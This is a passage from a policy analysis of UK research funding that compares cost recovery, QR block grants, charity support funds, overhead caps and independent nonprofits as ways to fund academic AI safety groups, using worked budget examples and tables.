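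UKRI has not raised it since, either. It has mainly told applicants to cost their bids honestly and covered some extra costs that arise during a grant. It has also promised to improve the value of the fees it pays for doctoral students by 2030, and is studying what their training costs. This could help AI safety groups with several students, because universities recover less than half the cost of doctoral training. UKRI plans to develop further measures on cost recovery in 2026–27, but has not said what they will be.

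Even honest costing would reduce the volume of research. At the 69.8 percent that universities actually recovered in 2024–25, £100 million of council funding went with about £143 million of research. If every project recovered the full 80 percent, the same money would support £125 million, about an eighth less. (Part of that difference may come from how universities measure their costs.)

Universities UK reports that the money universities draw from other sources to cover research losses grew from £3.9 billion in 2016–17 to £6.2 billion in 2023–24, and argues that efficiency savings could not close a gap of that size. Yet it does not explicitly ask for a higher percentage of the cost in any of its ten recommendations to UKRI, other public funders and government. The closest it comes is a request to keep discussing "appropriate funding levels". Universities may be reluctant to ask for a higher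 rate because it would probably mean fewer grants.

Fewer grants would mean fewer research posts, and junior researchers would probably suffer most. Research managers at ARMA's workshops were already especially worried about early- and mid-career researchers. Jay, Jensen and Gurteen (2026), three staff at the University of Nottingham, argue in *Research may lose money. Cutting it could lose universities even more* that cutting research could cost universities more than it saves, for example if they fell in the league tables and lost overseas students' fees.

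A higher rate could hurt a small AI safety group even if its university gained. Suppose a fifth of applications succeed when grants cover 80 percent of the full economic cost. If grants covered 100 percent, with the same budget and number of applications, only 16 percent would succeed, so the group would be less likely to get its researcher. The university would still receive an average of £23,680 for each application like the example project, because the larger grant exactly offsets the lower chance of winning it. But it would spend an average of £2,800 less on new salaries and computing, which would improve its finances by that amount.

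With a smaller increase, to 85 percent, the example project would bring in £125,800 and UKRI could fund about 6 percent fewer projects.

### More QR funding

A larger block grant (QR) would help universities cover losses on grants from every funder, including foundations that will not change their rules. In spring 2025 the block grant was at risk of being cut. Research England had modelled cuts of up to £100 million, but ministers then backed the existing system, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI budget quells fears over dual support research system* (2025). QR has since risen, but the 1.88 percent increase for the academic year 2026–27 was below UKRI's 2.48 percent allowance for inflation on grants.

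The table shows the plans in UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* by financial year. The third column assumes inflation of 1.7 percent a year, the rate at which the budget grows after 2027–28. The last column assumes universities' costs rise by 4.5 percent a year, as the typical indirect rate did between 2020–21 and 2025–26.

| Financial year | QR in cash (£ million) | After 1.7% inflation (£ million) | After 4.5% cost growth (£ million) |
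|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | 2,258 | 2,258 | 2,258 |
| 2027–28 | 2,161 | 2,125 | 2,068 |
| 2028–29 | 2,197 | 2,124 | 2,012 |
| 2029–30 | 2,234 | 2,124 | 1,958 |

The drop in 2027–28 is partly due to UKRI moving some money to other budget lines. UKRI is also phasing out temporary funds worth about 3 percent of QR, or £68 million, and says universities will get the equivalent through more applicant-led grants. UKRI (2026) has promised to protect the remaining "core" QR in real terms, but if universities' costs keep rising faster than general inflation, it will cover less of their research each year.

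The funds that Research England will close include those for research culture and for work with policymakers, according to Times Higher Education's *Research England to close schemes in overhaul of targeted funding* (2026). AI safety groups that advise government may have benefited from the policy funding. They could apply for project grants instead, but would have to compete for them.

UKRI intends to provide about 64p of block grant for every £1 on the project side of dual support. At that ratio, £118,400 for the example project would correspond to about £75,800 of block grant, far more than the £29,600 that UKRI leaves uncovered. But universities also use QR to support charity projects, doctoral training and research that has no grant. Covering their £1,100 million shortfall on research-council work in 2024–25 with new money would have required increasing the block grant by about half.

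The main weakness of QR as a way to help AI safety is that universities can spend it on any research. Suppose the government added £100 million, and a university with 1,000 researchers received 1 percent of it. If the university shared the money equally among them, the example project would get £1,100. A university that prioritised AI safety could give the group much more, perhaps to pay a researcher for the months between two grants. Project funders are unlikely to pay for that, so even a small amount of QR could be valuable.

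The British Academy wants universities to face harder questions about cross-subsidy and how concentrated research funding should be, according to Times Higher Education's *Sustaining UK's dual-support research system 'requires trade-offs'* (2026). The white paper proposes that block grants encourage universities to specialise, and Research England's review of the formula is meant to bring this about. Specialisation could help AI safety groups at universities that choose computing and harm those at universities that choose something else.

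From 2027–28, universities may spend the Research Capital Investment Fund, a separate block grant for buildings and equipment, only on maintaining and renewing what they have, and must compete for money for new facilities. *A suite of changes to Research England funding, unpacked* (Salmon and Coe, 2026) reports that Research England will also cap each university's allocation at an estimated £8 million a year. In 2026–27 Oxford received £17.1 million, and Cambridge, UCL, Imperial, Bristol and Manchester also received more than £8 million each. The changes affect groups that use university computers, and AI safety groups at several of these universities may have to rely more on cloud computing that they can charge to a grant.

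### A larger charity support fund

The Institute of Cancer Research's *Create a sustainable funding model for research in universities* calls on the government to raise the Charity Research Support Fund from about 18p for each £1 of charity income to its 2008 level of 33p, which would cost an extra £176 million a year. The fund began with £135.5 million a year, which the government hoped to double by 2010–11. Its current £223 million is below that target even before adjusting for inflation.

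At 33p per pound of grant, a UK charity's £70,000 grant for the example project would bring the university another £23,100, and the university would recover 63 percent of the project's full cost instead of 56 percent. An eligible £90,200 grant from Coefficient Giving would bring another £29,800, for a total of about £120,000. That would be slightly more than UKRI pays, so a university would have little financial reason to prefer the UKRI grant.

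Universities UK wants charities and universities to make the case for this funding together, in all four nations of the UK. The white paper commits the government only to working with charities on the problem. A fund paying a fixed rate would create a difficulty for the government by letting private donors decide how some public money is spent. If philanthropists doubled their support for AI safety, the government would have to pay more too, whether or not it considered the subject a priority. If UKRI had to find the £176 million from its existing budget, other QR or project grants would shrink.

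The Institute of Cancer Research's cheaper alternative is to limit how much charity income each university can count. It calculates that 112 of the 115 institutions in the fund would receive 80 percent more, while the government would need to add much less money. The other three are presumably those with the most charity income, likely large research universities. A new AI safety grant to a university already over the limit would earn no top-up. The example project on Coefficient Giving's terms would then recover 61 percent of its cost there, but much more at a smaller university.

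The government could instead widen eligibility to cover grants that a foundation arranges directly with a professor. Without a larger budget, other universities would receive slightly less. If another £20 million of philanthropic income became eligible, the rate would fall from 18p to about 17.7p.

The stronger objection is that open competition and peer review give the public some assurance about research that the government did not choose. A foundation could avoid the problem by running open calls with outside reviewers, which would help its grantees qualify under the present rules. However, decisions would be slower and more applications would fail.

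### Higher overhead caps

Philanthropic funders could also pay more themselves. The table shows what Coefficient Giving would pay for the example project under different limits, if the university charged for the professor's time.

| Limit on overheads, as a share of direct costs | Grant | Share of full cost | Projects from £10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (current) | £90,200 | 61% | 110 |
| 15% | £94,300 | 64% | 106 |
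| 25% | £102,500 | 69% | 97 |
| 44% | £118,100 | 80% | 84 |
| 80% | £147,600 | almost 100% | 67 |

Funders argue that a low limit lets more of their money reach research. A foundation with £10 million would have to give up 26 of its 110 projects to match UKRI's rate. UK charities also have donors who expect their gifts to go directly to research, according to the Institute of Cancer Research. A donor who gave £100 to prevent dangerous AI might object if much of it paid for a university's personnel department.

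Funders can also argue that universities' standard overhead rates are negotiable. Many universities publish a minimum rate and then waive it, especially for charities, so a foundation that offered 44 percent might have been able to pay only 10. A university-wide indirect rate may also overstate how much a group of mathematicians adds to the cost of central services.

A university may accept a low rate from a foundation because a senior professor insists or because it has spare capacity this year, so its acceptance doesn't show that its costs are low. The low rate leaves it with less money for the administrators who handle contracts and recruitment, and delays in that work can hold up the foundation's own projects. Low limits also leave other people to pay. If a foundation wants its whole £10 million to go to AI safety, overseas students' fees may in effect pay for the offices.

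A modest increase in the limit might remove the worst of the problem. For a university with neither spare staff time nor spare space, a limit of 14 percent would cover the £2,800 gap between Coefficient Giving's grant and the extra spending. At 15 percent, which Coefficient Giving typically allows other organisations, the grant would exceed the extra spending by £1,300, and the funder could still support 106 projects instead of 110. This seems better value than paying the full economic cost, unless universities would otherwise refuse many good projects.

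A funder could keep its 10 percent limit but accept more items as direct costs. Universities UK asks charities to treat as direct any cost that a university can attribute to a project and support with evidence. It also wants charities to publish clear rules on which costs they will pay, and to honour at audit the costs they accepted in the application.

For an AI safety group, the best candidates for direct charging are metered time on a university's computing cluster, office space and part of an administrator's salary. If Coefficient Giving accepted the £11,000 estates charge in the example and £5,000 for an administrator whose pay was already in the indirect costs, the grant would be £107,800, or 73 percent of the full cost. The university would have to remove these items from its overheads to avoid charging for them twice.

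This would suit funders that distrust average rates, because they would know what they were paying for. But the university would have to record who used which room and how an administrator spent the week. For one researcher at a desk, keeping those records could use up a good part of the extra money. A flat 15 percent would raise less but require no new records.

### Nonprofits outside universities

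A funder can avoid a university's overheads by supporting an independent nonprofit. Coefficient Giving will fund an organisation without charitable status if it legally exists and has a bank account in its own name, though the checks may take longer. A new group can also use a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that receives and administers the grant on the group's behalf.

At its usual 15 percent, Coefficient Giving would give a nonprofit £12,300 for overheads on the example project. A university would calculate estates and indirect costs of £66,000 for the same staff. The nonprofit has no students or lecture theatres, but it would have less than a fifth of that amount. If its office cost as much as the university's estates charge, it would have £1,300 left for accounts, payroll, insurance and legal advice.

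The leader's salary is a bigger problem for a small group. A university pays the professor for the rest of the year, while a nonprofit with a full-time leader has to cover the whole £120,000 salary. With one researcher and £10,000 for computing and travel, its direct costs would be £190,000 and the grant would be £218,500. That is more than twice what Coefficient Giving would pay a university for the example project. The funder would get a full-time leader for the money, but might have wanted only the researcher.

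The nonprofit's finances improve with size. Ten researchers, one full-time leader and £100,000 for computing and travel would cost £820,000, and a 15 percent allowance would add £123,000. If the nonprofit rented space for £5,000 a person, half the estates rate in the example, it would have £68,000 of the allowance left, enough for an administrator and some professional fees. Its total grant would be £943,000, about 5 percent more than the £902,000 for ten of the example projects at a university, but the funder would avoid the university's procedures for hiring and contracts.

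Independence also has disadvantages that do not appear in the budget. A nonprofit outside higher education gets no QR or top-up from the Charity Research Support Fund, and has no teaching surplus to cover a bad year. If its main funder withdrew, its leader could lose their job along with everyone else, whereas a professor would normally keep a permanent post. The nonprofit would also need a university partner to award doctorates, which matters because the field needs to train more researchers.

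A mixed arrangement could suit a small group better, with the nonprofit employing the researcher and paying the university £12,000 for the professor's 22 days. The university's full economic cost would fall to £18,000, because most of the overheads in the example come from employing the researcher. Its shortfall would be £6,000 instead of £57,800. The researcher might lose access to seminars, the library and colleagues unless the university offered a visiting position. If it also offered a desk and a library card, some of the overheads would return.
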